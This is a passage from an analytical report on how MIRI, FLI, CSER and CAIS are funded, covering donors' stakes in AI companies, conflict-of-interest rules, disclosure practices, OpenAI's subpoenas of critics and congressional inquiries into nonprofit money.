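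Thiel had been giving to MIRI for about five years when his venture firm, Founders Fund, became an early investor in DeepMind. In December 2015 he joined others in pledging money to start OpenAI, and his support for MIRI ended that year. He eventually complained that MIRI was holding AI back, which makes it hard to argue that he funded MIRI to raise the value of his AI shares.

Musk was also an early DeepMind investor. A year after Google bought DeepMind, and before he co-founded OpenAI, he promised FLI $10 million. Because he paid in instalments, he was probably still funding FLI's grants while he sat on OpenAI's board, which he left in 2018. He founded xAI in 2023, and it is now part of his business SpaceXAI. He also has an interest in Anthropic's success. According to a Fortune headline from May 2026, he would take $4 billion to become its "data landlord".

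### Sizing the five kinds of tie

The next table lists separately the money from AI companies, their founders, their investors and their employees. It also lists the positions that connect the organizations with the companies. The investor row counts all gifts from people who have ever held a stake, including gifts they made before buying it.

| | MIRI | FLI | CSER | CAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | None known | None known | None known | $333,333 |
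| Founders | Part of Musk's grants through FLI | Probably $6 million to $10 million | Part of a £1 million grant | None known |
| Investors | About $33 million | At least $2.4 million | At least £0.2 million, and part of the same £1 million | About $22.8 million |
| Employees | None identified | None identified | None identified | None identified |
| Posts | None known | Tallinn is a director | Musk was an adviser | Hendrycks has advised companies; Tallinn was a director in 2023 |

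The $33 million is a little over half of what MIRI's largest donors have given. Nearly $15 million of it was given before Anthropic existed. The rest of the large gifts came from Vitalik Buterin and the anonymous cryptocurrency investors, and it is not publicly known whether the anonymous investors own shares in AI companies.

For CSER, the investors' share would rise from about 6 percent to 27 percent if the centre had received all of the £1 million it shared with Oxford. FLI's share is small because Buterin's gift was so large. Even if every dollar FLI raised before 2021 came from people with ties to AI companies, that money would make up less than 3 percent of the total.

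CAIS is the clearest case of funding tied to AI companies. FTX, Open Philanthropy and Tallinn supplied about $22.4 million of the roughly $27.6 million it received from 2022 to 2024. FTX and Tallinn were Anthropic shareholders, and Open Philanthropy spent the money of people who were. If CAIS gave back the whole FTX gift, the other two would still account for about three-quarters of the remaining money. The share could be higher if any of the donors who gave anonymously through donor-advised funds also had such ties.

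Donations from lab employees are hard to find in any of these records, because staff can give through donor-advised funds. For example, CAIS received $50,000 through Daffy in 2024, and KSL names Daffy as one of the firms Anthropic works with on its employees' giving. But anyone can give through Daffy, so this example shows only how a lab employee's gift would appear in the records.

### Posts on both sides

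SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a profile for an AI conference in Singapore, lists Tallinn as a member of CAIS's board in December 2023. He awarded CAIS and its Action Fund more than $5 million in 2024. If he was still on the board then, CAIS's largest known donor that year also helped oversee it and was an investor in one of the companies it wanted regulated.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, has advised xAI since Musk launched it in 2023. In 2024 he became an adviser to Scale AI, CAIS's partner on Humanity's Last Exam. He takes a one-dollar salary and no shares from each company. Those terms remove most of the financial motive, but an adviser still gains access and personal ties.

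Hendrycks had more trouble over Gray Swan, a company he helped found that tests AI systems for weaknesses. In 2024, critics pointed out that a law like SB 1047, which the CAIS Action Fund was then co-sponsoring, could bring such a company customers. He said he would give up his shares and continue as an unpaid adviser. This conflict was more direct than owning part of Anthropic, because the regulation itself would increase demand for safety testing.

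### What does FLI's rule cover?

The Future of Life Institute refuses donations from "Big Tech" and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. It names Anthropic and SpaceXAI as examples. The institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says that donors other than Tallinn have no role in its decisions.

The rule applies to companies, so it leaves many of the ties in the table untouched:

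- An investor in Anthropic may give to FLI. Tallinn has done so in the past.
- An employee may give, even if the whole gift comes from selling the employer's shares.
- A founder may give. SpaceXAI can't donate, but Musk himself still could.
- A director may own shares. FLI leaves this to its separate policy on conflicts of interest.

It is less clear whether FLI would accept money from a charity linked to a company. OpenAI's nonprofit controls a business that is trying to build general AI, so a strict reading of the rule would exclude the nonprofit's money, though someone could argue that the nonprofit is not itself a company.

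FLI's published rule doesn't cover its own investments either. The Lightcone Foundation, which holds most of FLI's known savings, has invested them mainly in listed securities, with some in unnamed private companies. A fund that tracks the American stock market would hold shares in Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. Tallinn has described FLI's policy as roughly like his own, which is to invest in AI and spend the money on making it safer. If he is right, FLI has more money to spend on its campaign when AI companies do well.

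The rule is still useful because it stops a company from using FLI's name to improve its reputation, and because FLI's staff don't have to wonder whether a report will lose them next year's grant. The rule is easy to keep because, with Buterin's gift, FLI doesn't need companies' money.

It is unclear whether the other three have a written rule of this kind. CAIS accepted the payment from OpenAI's nonprofit, so it can't have had a rule as broad as FLI's at the time. CSER relies on Cambridge's checks, which consider donors individually and do not rule out an industry. MIRI has had less need for a rule because it campaigns to shut AI companies down, so few of them would want to fund it.

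### Do the donors gain from alarm?

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", meaning that it was scaring people in order to bend the rules in its favor. Fortune (2025) reports that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long rebuttal.

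Sacks was attacking a company, but the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a similar argument against the whole safety movement in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared the movement to the campaign for Prohibition in the United States, in which sincere Baptists wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers stood to profit. He added that some of the apparent Baptists in AI were paid to be alarmed. Andreessen also had a financial interest, because his firm invests in AI start-ups that would have to obey new rules.

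For the four organizations, the argument must also link the companies' gains to the donors. If the warnings make AI seem powerful and the rules burden small rivals most, the leading companies' shares should rise, making the donors who own them richer.

Anthropic's own documents support this argument less than they appear to. In its IPO filing, the company acknowledged that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. That might look like boasting, but companies list every danger they can think of in such filings, partly so that investors can't sue them later for hiding one.

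These organizations ask for policies that could make shares in AI companies worth much less. MIRI wants an international halt, and FLI's 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause. Tallinn signed that letter and told Semafor he was disappointed that Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company doesn't sign petitions as a matter of policy. Tallinn also wanted governments to limit the computing power used to train any new model. Anthropic's value depends on selling better models every year, so a strict limit could destroy much of it.

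A rough calculation shows why this reply is strong but not conclusive. Suppose a halt would cut the value of Tallinn's shares by 90 percent. Each percentage point that his giving added to the chance of a halt would then cost him about $140 million on average, almost as much as he has given to AI safety. But if the publicity raised Anthropic's value by 1 percent, he would gain $156 million, so a donor who thought a halt would never happen could profit from funding a campaign for one.

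A short pause can also help a company that is behind. The 2023 letter set its threshold at GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, so OpenAI's competitors could have spent the six months catching up. Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated xAI. MIRI's proposal would not give competitors this chance, because it would stop everyone and has no fixed end date.

Tallinn told Semafor that he invested because he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", and friends say he believes a less careful investor would otherwise have taken his place. According to ERR News, citing the *WSJ*, he thinks he can do the most good by investing in AI companies and giving the returns to safety nonprofits.

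If someone else would have bought the shares anyway, Tallinn's money did little to speed up AI. But any investor with similar fears could reason the same way, and together they may have made a real difference to Anthropic's start. Tallinn has conceded that the criticism is fair from this point of view. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has worried about AI for many years, turned down a chance to invest. By 2023 Tallinn thought his plan to steer the companies from within had failed.

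### The opposite complaint

Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, of refusing to fund her "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes her, along with a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the site had no obvious reason to give the charge undue space.

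If Andreessen is right, we would expect rich shareholders to pay for the loudest warnings, but if Elmore is right, we would expect them to avoid anyone who seriously threatens their company and support groups that work with it.

Moskovitz's record fits her account well. In the years when he and his wife owned Anthropic shares, MIRI received no general grants from their money, while CAIS, whose extinction statement Anthropic's chief executive signed, received $12.5 million. His $10 million for MIRI came after they had given the shares away. But MIRI had plenty of cash after 2021, which could also explain the lack of grants, and Open Philanthropy stopped funding CAIS while the couple still owned the shares. One donor's grants are too few to show a pattern.

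Tallinn's giving is evidence against her argument. He owned shares in AI companies throughout and still gave $1,017,000 to PauseAI Global in 2026. MIRI also received most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund after MIRI began to campaign for a halt to AI development.

### What evidence would help?

SB 1047 is one test of how the organizations behave when a donor's company wants something different from what they want. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it while the CAIS Action Fund was campaigning for the bill. Anthropic later said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it. The bill's duties fell on the developers of the largest models, so small rivals would have escaped most of them, which isn't what one would expect from a scheme to protect Anthropic.

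Private records might provide better evidence. Records showing that a group softened its position after a donor emailed to ask for that, or dropped a proposal soon after a donor's company objected to it, would support the critics. Minutes showing that Tallinn left the room when FLI's board discussed Anthropic would support FLI.

In 2025, the panel of independent experts that grades the main AI companies for FLI's safety index gave Anthropic the highest mark. Because Tallinn is both an FLI director and an Anthropic shareholder, it would help to compare the panel's marks with those from reviewers whose sponsors have no Anthropic shareholder on the board. Anthropic might well come first there too, since many others share Tallinn's view that it takes safety more seriously than its competitors.

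### What has Anthropic's rise meant for donations?

Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $380 billion in February 2026. By June it was worth $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). It went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and its shares rose 17 percent on the first day. By 24 November they had fallen below the IPO price, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, which put the company's value at a little over $1 trillion.

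Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. The company is putting 5 percent of its shares into its own public benefit fund. It also matches shares that its employees pledge to charity, giving three for each share from longer-serving staff and one for each from newer staff. About half of employees take part, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

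UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimate that Anthropic staff have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's matching shares could be worth another $53 billion. These figures depend on the share price and on people keeping their pledges. The founders' pledges are voluntary, and they can withdraw them.

None of this has visibly reached the four organizations yet. Employees had a chance to sell up to $6 billion of shares in early 2026, but many can't sell or give away most of what they own until the spring of 2027. Paper wealth also doesn't automatically lead to gifts. Tallinn's awards to CAIS fell while his fortune was growing.

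Moskovitz and Tuna's shares may matter sooner, because a nonprofit already owns them. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* puts the stake at $500 million when they transferred it, but nobody has confirmed that figure. If it is right, the stake would have been worth between $4 billion and $12 billion at the IPO, depending on when in 2025 they transferred it, and somewhat less if later funding rounds diluted it. Money from that stake would be tied directly to an AI company, unlike the Facebook money that paid for their earlier grants.

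Donations from AI company employees could quickly change the finances of small charities. If MIRI received one dollar of every thousand that employees have pledged, it would get about $23 million, nearly three years of its planned spending. Transformer expects little of the pledged money to go to MIRI or PauseAI, and more to go to groups that work alongside the companies.

Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky wrote that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. A group that tests Anthropic's models might therefore rely on donations from people whose wealth depends on the results.

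The matching scheme could also make FLI's rule hard to apply. If a longer-serving employee gave FLI $100,000 in shares, Anthropic would add $300,000, which the rule would require FLI to refuse. But if the employee and the company both paid into a donor-advised fund, FLI might see only a $400,000 grant from the fund's sponsor and would have to ask where the money came from.

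## How open have the organizations been about their donors?

American law lets MIRI, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) withhold their donors' names from the public, so what they publish is largely their own choice. The table covers what each organization discloses itself and leaves out facts that come only from donors.

| | MIRI | FLI | CSER | CAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
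| Donors named | About 180, who gave $5,000 or more and agreed | Musk, Buterin, Tallinn and one smaller donor | At least eight | Unclear |
| Amounts given | Lifetime total for each | None | None on its lists of funders | Unclear |
| Tax returns and audits | Both on its website | Latest tax return on its website, audits in the German lobby register | None of its own | Tax return public by law |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | Unclear | Published | Unclear, but Cambridge vets gifts | Unclear |
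| Last update | 30 April 2026 | Between June and November 2026 | Undated | Unclear |

### MIRI's list and the donor who isn't on it

MIRI discloses the most about its donors. Its list covers fewer than 4 percent of its 4,872 contributors, but those donors have given $39.8 million in total. The list gives each donor's total, including $33,104 from Victoria Krakovna, one of FLI's directors.

The totals have no dates, however, so they don't show who funded a particular year. They also include matching money that a donor's gift brought in, so some donors gave less than the list suggests. The list leaves out Dustin Moskovitz's $10 million gift.

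The largest gap comes from donors who did not want to be named. MIRI separately lists the twelve donors who have given at least $500,000, and three of them are anonymous Ethereum investors. One is apparently MIRI's largest donor ever. If the estimates given earlier are right, the three have given about $21 million, more than half as much as everyone on the named list combined.

MIRI published many details of the biggest of these gifts, including the type of token, the sale price and the yearly spending limits, but not the donor's name. The name matters mainly because readers can't check without it whether the donor owns part of an AI company. MIRI could ask the donor and publish the answer without naming them.

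MIRI's website has accountants' reports for every year from 2012 to 2024, a longer run than FLI's. But MIRI doesn't expect to publish its 2025 report until late 2026, while FLI's auditor signed its 2025 accounts on 16 June.

### FLI's website and FLI's accounts

The Future of Life Institute tells the public much more about its spending than about its income. It names Buterin as its largest donor and calls his gift "widely-reported", but doesn't give the amount. It reports more than 1,800 donations since 2014. That count makes its support look broader than it was in 2025, when all donors except the Lightcone Foundation gave a total of $36,821.

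The Future of Life Institute's page improved during 2026. In June it still showed unaudited percentages for 2024. By November the institute had replaced them with dollar amounts from the 2025 audit and added a link to its latest tax return. It also now credits Musk with "seed funding" for its first grant programme, instead of saying he "funded" it. This is more accurate because Open Philanthropy paid for part of the first round.

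The description of FLI's income became less informative. The June version put 2024 income from "individual and new donors" at $85,000, but the section on 2025 has no figure. FLI wrote that it had done "limited fundraising" and that "our funds functioning as an endowment" had covered the difference between income and spending.

Accountants use that phrase for money that a charity's board has chosen to invest as if it were an endowment. A donor to a true endowment requires the charity to keep the original sum, but a board can spend its own reserve whenever it likes. Buterin attached no conditions, so the phrase is more accurate than "endowment", which FLI used in June.

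According to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 audit, FLI spent $46.2 million that year and ended it with $2.9 million in cash and no investments. It raised $3.7 million by selling investments, and its net assets fell by only $811,000. Almost all the rest of the money it spent came from Lightcone, the donor that provided 99 percent of its revenue.

FLI's wording is fair if Lightcone's savings count as FLI's own, which is a reasonable view because the money came from FLI and much the same people control both bodies. But someone who reads only the website would think that FLI holds a large reserve, while someone who reads only the audit would think that FLI depends on one rich donor. One sentence about Lightcone on the website would prevent both mistakes. The audit also contradicts the claim of "limited fundraising", since it records that FLI did no fundraising in 2025.

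### How FLI describes Tallinn's influence

FLI also rewrote its account of Jaan Tallinn's role between June and November. In June it wrote that "With the exception of Jaan Tallinn", who had a seat on the board, "donors do not influence FLI's positions". In November it wrote that Tallinn "takes part in decisions as one of five directors" and is subject to the same conflict-of-interest rules as the other four. It added, "No other donor past or present influences FLI's positions."

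Both versions acknowledge Tallinn's influence. The later one is more useful because it explains where that influence comes from and adds that he has given money to FLI in the past.

Another edit describes a smaller role for the whole board. In June, FLI wrote that its positions were "decided by our five-member Board of Directors and internal FLI teams". In November, it wrote that its teams develop the positions and the board "makes sure that these positions are in line with our mission". Together, the edits change the description of Tallinn from one of five people who help decide FLI's policies to one of five who check them. It is unclear whether the board's work changed.

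FLI doesn't explain the new wording on either version of the page. In August its *Frequently Asked Questions* still had the older account, in which the board helped decide policy and Tallinn was the only donor with a say. That page also explains what the Future of Life Foundation is but doesn't mention Lightcone.

FLI's claim that no other donor has influence is hard to reconcile with the accounts. Its main donor in 2025 was Lightcone, whose board overlaps with FLI's. FLI is presumably referring only to donors outside the group.

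FLI is the only one of the four known to publish its conflict-of-interest policy. The policy is relevant to payments to directors as well as to Tallinn's Anthropic shares. In 2025 FLI paid one director $333,185 in consulting fees and what appears to be a different director $470,826 in salary. The audit doesn't name them, but FLI's tax return for that year should.

### CSER and CAIS by the same test

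CSER names its funders but usually doesn't say how much they gave, and its list is probably incomplete. The funders themselves disclosed most of the known amounts. A reader can ask Cambridge for more details through a freedom of information request.

It is unclear what CAIS publishes about its donors. The known names and sums come mainly from grantmakers' websites, tax filings and bankruptcy lawyers, and about $3.6 million of its 2024 income has no named source. These gaps are a reason to be cautious about the CAIS column in the table, but they don't prove that CAIS has tried to hide anything.

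California requires a charity with at least $2 million in yearly revenue to have an audit and let the public inspect it. CAIS is in San Francisco and passed that threshold in its first year. If it repaid a large part of FTX's gift, the notes to its audited accounts should mention the settlement.

Hostile groups have claimed more about these gaps than the evidence supports. In its report *The $43 Billion Machine*, the Bull Moose Project, an America First campaign group, accuses a network that includes CAIS and FLI of helping Moskovitz and other donors "launder donor intent". But Open Philanthropy published the amounts and purposes of its grants to both, so Moskovitz's money is among the easiest to trace. The charge would better fit the anonymous gifts to CAIS.

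The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that Humans First, an AI campaign that appeals to Trump's supporters, grew out of a project that CAIS set up, with early funding from Open Philanthropy. Many of the people the campaign hopes to persuade would probably want to know that a major Democratic donor's money helped start it.

### The grant to a Swedish foundation

In 2022 the Nya Dagbladet Foundation, which has links to a Swedish newspaper of the same name, asked FLI to pay for a media project. Expo, a Swedish magazine that investigates the far right, learned of the proposal and on 13 January 2023 published an article that called the foundation pro-Nazi and named Musk in the headline.

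Max Tegmark, FLI's president, posted its reply on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to Tegmark, FLI liked the proposal at first but rejected it in November because of what it learned about the applicant. FLI told the foundation of its decision before Expo first asked about the grant on 15 December, and it paid nothing.

FLI disputed the label "pro-Nazi" by pointing out that the Swedish government had certified the foundation as a charity and given Nya Dagbladet $30,000 in 2021. This was a weak defence, since a government can subsidize a newspaper without sharing its views, and FLI had already turned the foundation down because of what it had learned. FLI didn't explain in its statement what it had learned.

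On 16 January Tegmark added that FLI found Nazi groups "despicable" and regretted not having understood the foundation sooner. He said FLI would improve its checks. In a separate comment he wrote that his brother had published articles in the newspaper but had never worked there or been paid. FLI's official statement does not mention the brother, though readers would naturally wonder whether the connection had helped the proposal.

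The dispute concerned a possible recipient of FLI's money, not a donor, but it exposed a weakness in the public records. Charities don't report grants they reject, and if FLI had approved this one, its tax return would have shown only a payment to an unnamed recipient in Europe. Either way, the public would probably have needed a journalist to learn who the intended recipient was.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

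In 2025 OpenAI tried to find out who was funding its critics. It was fighting a lawsuit with Musk, and either side in an American lawsuit can subpoena outsiders, or legally demand documents from them. A recipient can ask a judge to narrow or cancel the demand.

*OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (NBC News, 2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas. One was Encode, an AI policy group that FLI helped fund in 2024. OpenAI served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with two subpoenas in early August, one for the organization and one for him personally, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025).

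OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the subpoenas a normal part of the case. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he said Encode had taken Musk's side early on and OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, called the idea that competitors were behind the group's work "false and a distraction", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

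OpenAI had some reason to ask. Musk had funded FLI and now owned a rival AI company, and FLI had paid Encode, although by then FLI's money came from Buterin's gift. But OpenAI also demanded that the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, hand over all its communications with journalists and lawmakers. A donor list would have shown whether Musk was paying the group, and its emails with reporters had little to do with that.

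The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, denied any alliance with Musk and said his group had criticized Musk's company, xAI, even more harshly than it had OpenAI. He complained that insurers had refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*.

The third recipient named in these reports is the San Francisco Foundation, which had organized a petition to California's attorney general. It is unclear whether the others included FLI, MIRI or CAIS, though FLI would have been the obvious choice because Musk funded it early on. It is also unclear whether any of the groups gave donors' names to OpenAI's lawyers. Any names they did give may not have become public.

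### Congress and foreign money

No official inquiry in 2026 is known to have targeted any of the four organizations. Republicans in Congress asked several agencies to investigate who was paying for opposition to American AI, but they were mainly interested in Chinese influence and campaigns against data centers.

In June the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee and two colleagues asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for information about foreign campaigns to block data centers (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts*). In July six House members asked the Justice Department to look into foreign money in AI advocacy, but their letter did not mention any of the four organizations (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026).

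*Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, describes a third request, from 22 September. Two House chairmen asked the Treasury and the IRS whether charities had served foreign interests and whether donor-advised funds had hidden where the money came from. They focused on Neville Roy Singham, a billionaire in Shanghai, and claim that a network tied to him moved $278 million to American groups, partly through an anonymous donor-advised fund. RedState also notes that OpenAI had found Chinese accounts criticizing data centers but did not call ordinary opposition foreign-directed.

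The four organizations could still be affected if these inquiries led to new rules. At a House hearing in February, Sutherland (2026), who works for the watchdog Americans for Public Trust, testified that limits on foreign money were "virtually nonexistent" for nonprofits that work on policy. Tallinn, who is Estonian, has awarded $3.8 million to the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI laws. That appears to be legal, but a rule covering all foreign donors would include him.

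A narrower disclosure rule might not cover gifts from Jaan Tallinn, who is a private individual. *Gooden Calls for DOJ Probe Into Foreign Influence of U.S. AI Policy*, from Rep. Gooden's office, mentions Gooden's 2025 bill to make nonprofits disclose large gifts from foreign governments and political parties.

Another proposal from the February hearing would affect MIRI. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Six Key Moments* (2026) quotes a suggestion to add questions to tax returns about fiscal sponsorship, in which one charity receives money for another group's project. MIRI did this for AI Impacts, and its published totals don't separate that money from its own.

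In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, another nonprofit that works on AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* shows that he objected to its use of federal grants to promote state AI laws. FLI refuses government money, so it isn't open to the same objection.

The Republican chairmen behind these requests will lose their committees on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and gain the power to issue subpoenas, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Democrats have named Google and the Department of Homeland Security's technology contractors among their targets.

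### Should donors be able to stay anonymous?

The main argument for disclosure is that policy groups help write laws. In the Human Rights Foundation's *A Known Unknown*, researcher Ben Freeman describes how think tanks testify in Congress, brief its staff and sometimes help draft bills, and so "can effectively operate like lobbying firms". The CAIS Action Fund did similar work when it co-sponsored SB 1047. Legislators and voters can judge such advice better if they know who paid for it. A donor with shares in an AI company might want a bill that an ordinary supporter would oppose.

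Donors also have good reasons for privacy. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama have the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights group, because members could lose their jobs or face violence. In 2021 the court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their large donors, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential.

People who fund AI safety groups face milder versions of the same problem. Musk's name appeared in a headline about a grant that FLI never made and that he had no part in. An engineer at an AI company might not want colleagues to know that she supports a campaign to shut the company down. Large holders of cryptocurrency also worry about robbery, because coins handed over under threat are hard to recover. Any of these concerns might explain why MIRI's Ethereum investors want privacy, but their actual reasons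 are unclear.

These arguments are weaker for a person who supplies a large part of a budget than for small donors, whose names tell the public very little. A charity could publish the name of anyone who provided more than, say, a tenth of its income over three years, and keep other donors' names private. Under that rule, FLI would have to mention Lightcone on its website, and MIRI would have to either name its 2021 donor or turn down similar gifts in future. MIRI might reasonably think $15.6 million for its work was worth some loss of openness.

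### What the industry's own groups must disclose

The AI industry's political groups follow the same laws, and how much they must disclose about their donors depends on the kind of organization they set up. Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI rules, is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission.

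Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to a group that opposes curbs on AI. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm gave it $50 million. These gifts total $75 million, slightly more than the roughly $71 million MIRI has received since 2000, counting its listed donors, its three anonymous investors and Moskovitz's latest gift. The public knows who gave the $75 million and roughly what it was for.

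Leading the Future also has a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, which, like the CAIS Action Fund, does not have to name its donors publicly. Both could campaign on AI policy for years without the public learning who paid, although Tallinn's awards to the Action Fund are known because the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes them.

Both sides also pay people to talk about AI online. Build American AI has paid social media influencers to promote its message. FLI does something similar through a programme it calls a digital media accelerator, but it advertises the programme on its website and plans to spend $100,000 a month on it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The programme had funded 30 projects by April 2026. Viewers may still not know that FLI paid for a video unless its creator mentions it.

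The rules for super PACs have a gap that either side could use. A nonprofit such as Build American AI or the CAIS Action Fund can give money to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the donor. The nonprofit's own donors can remain anonymous.
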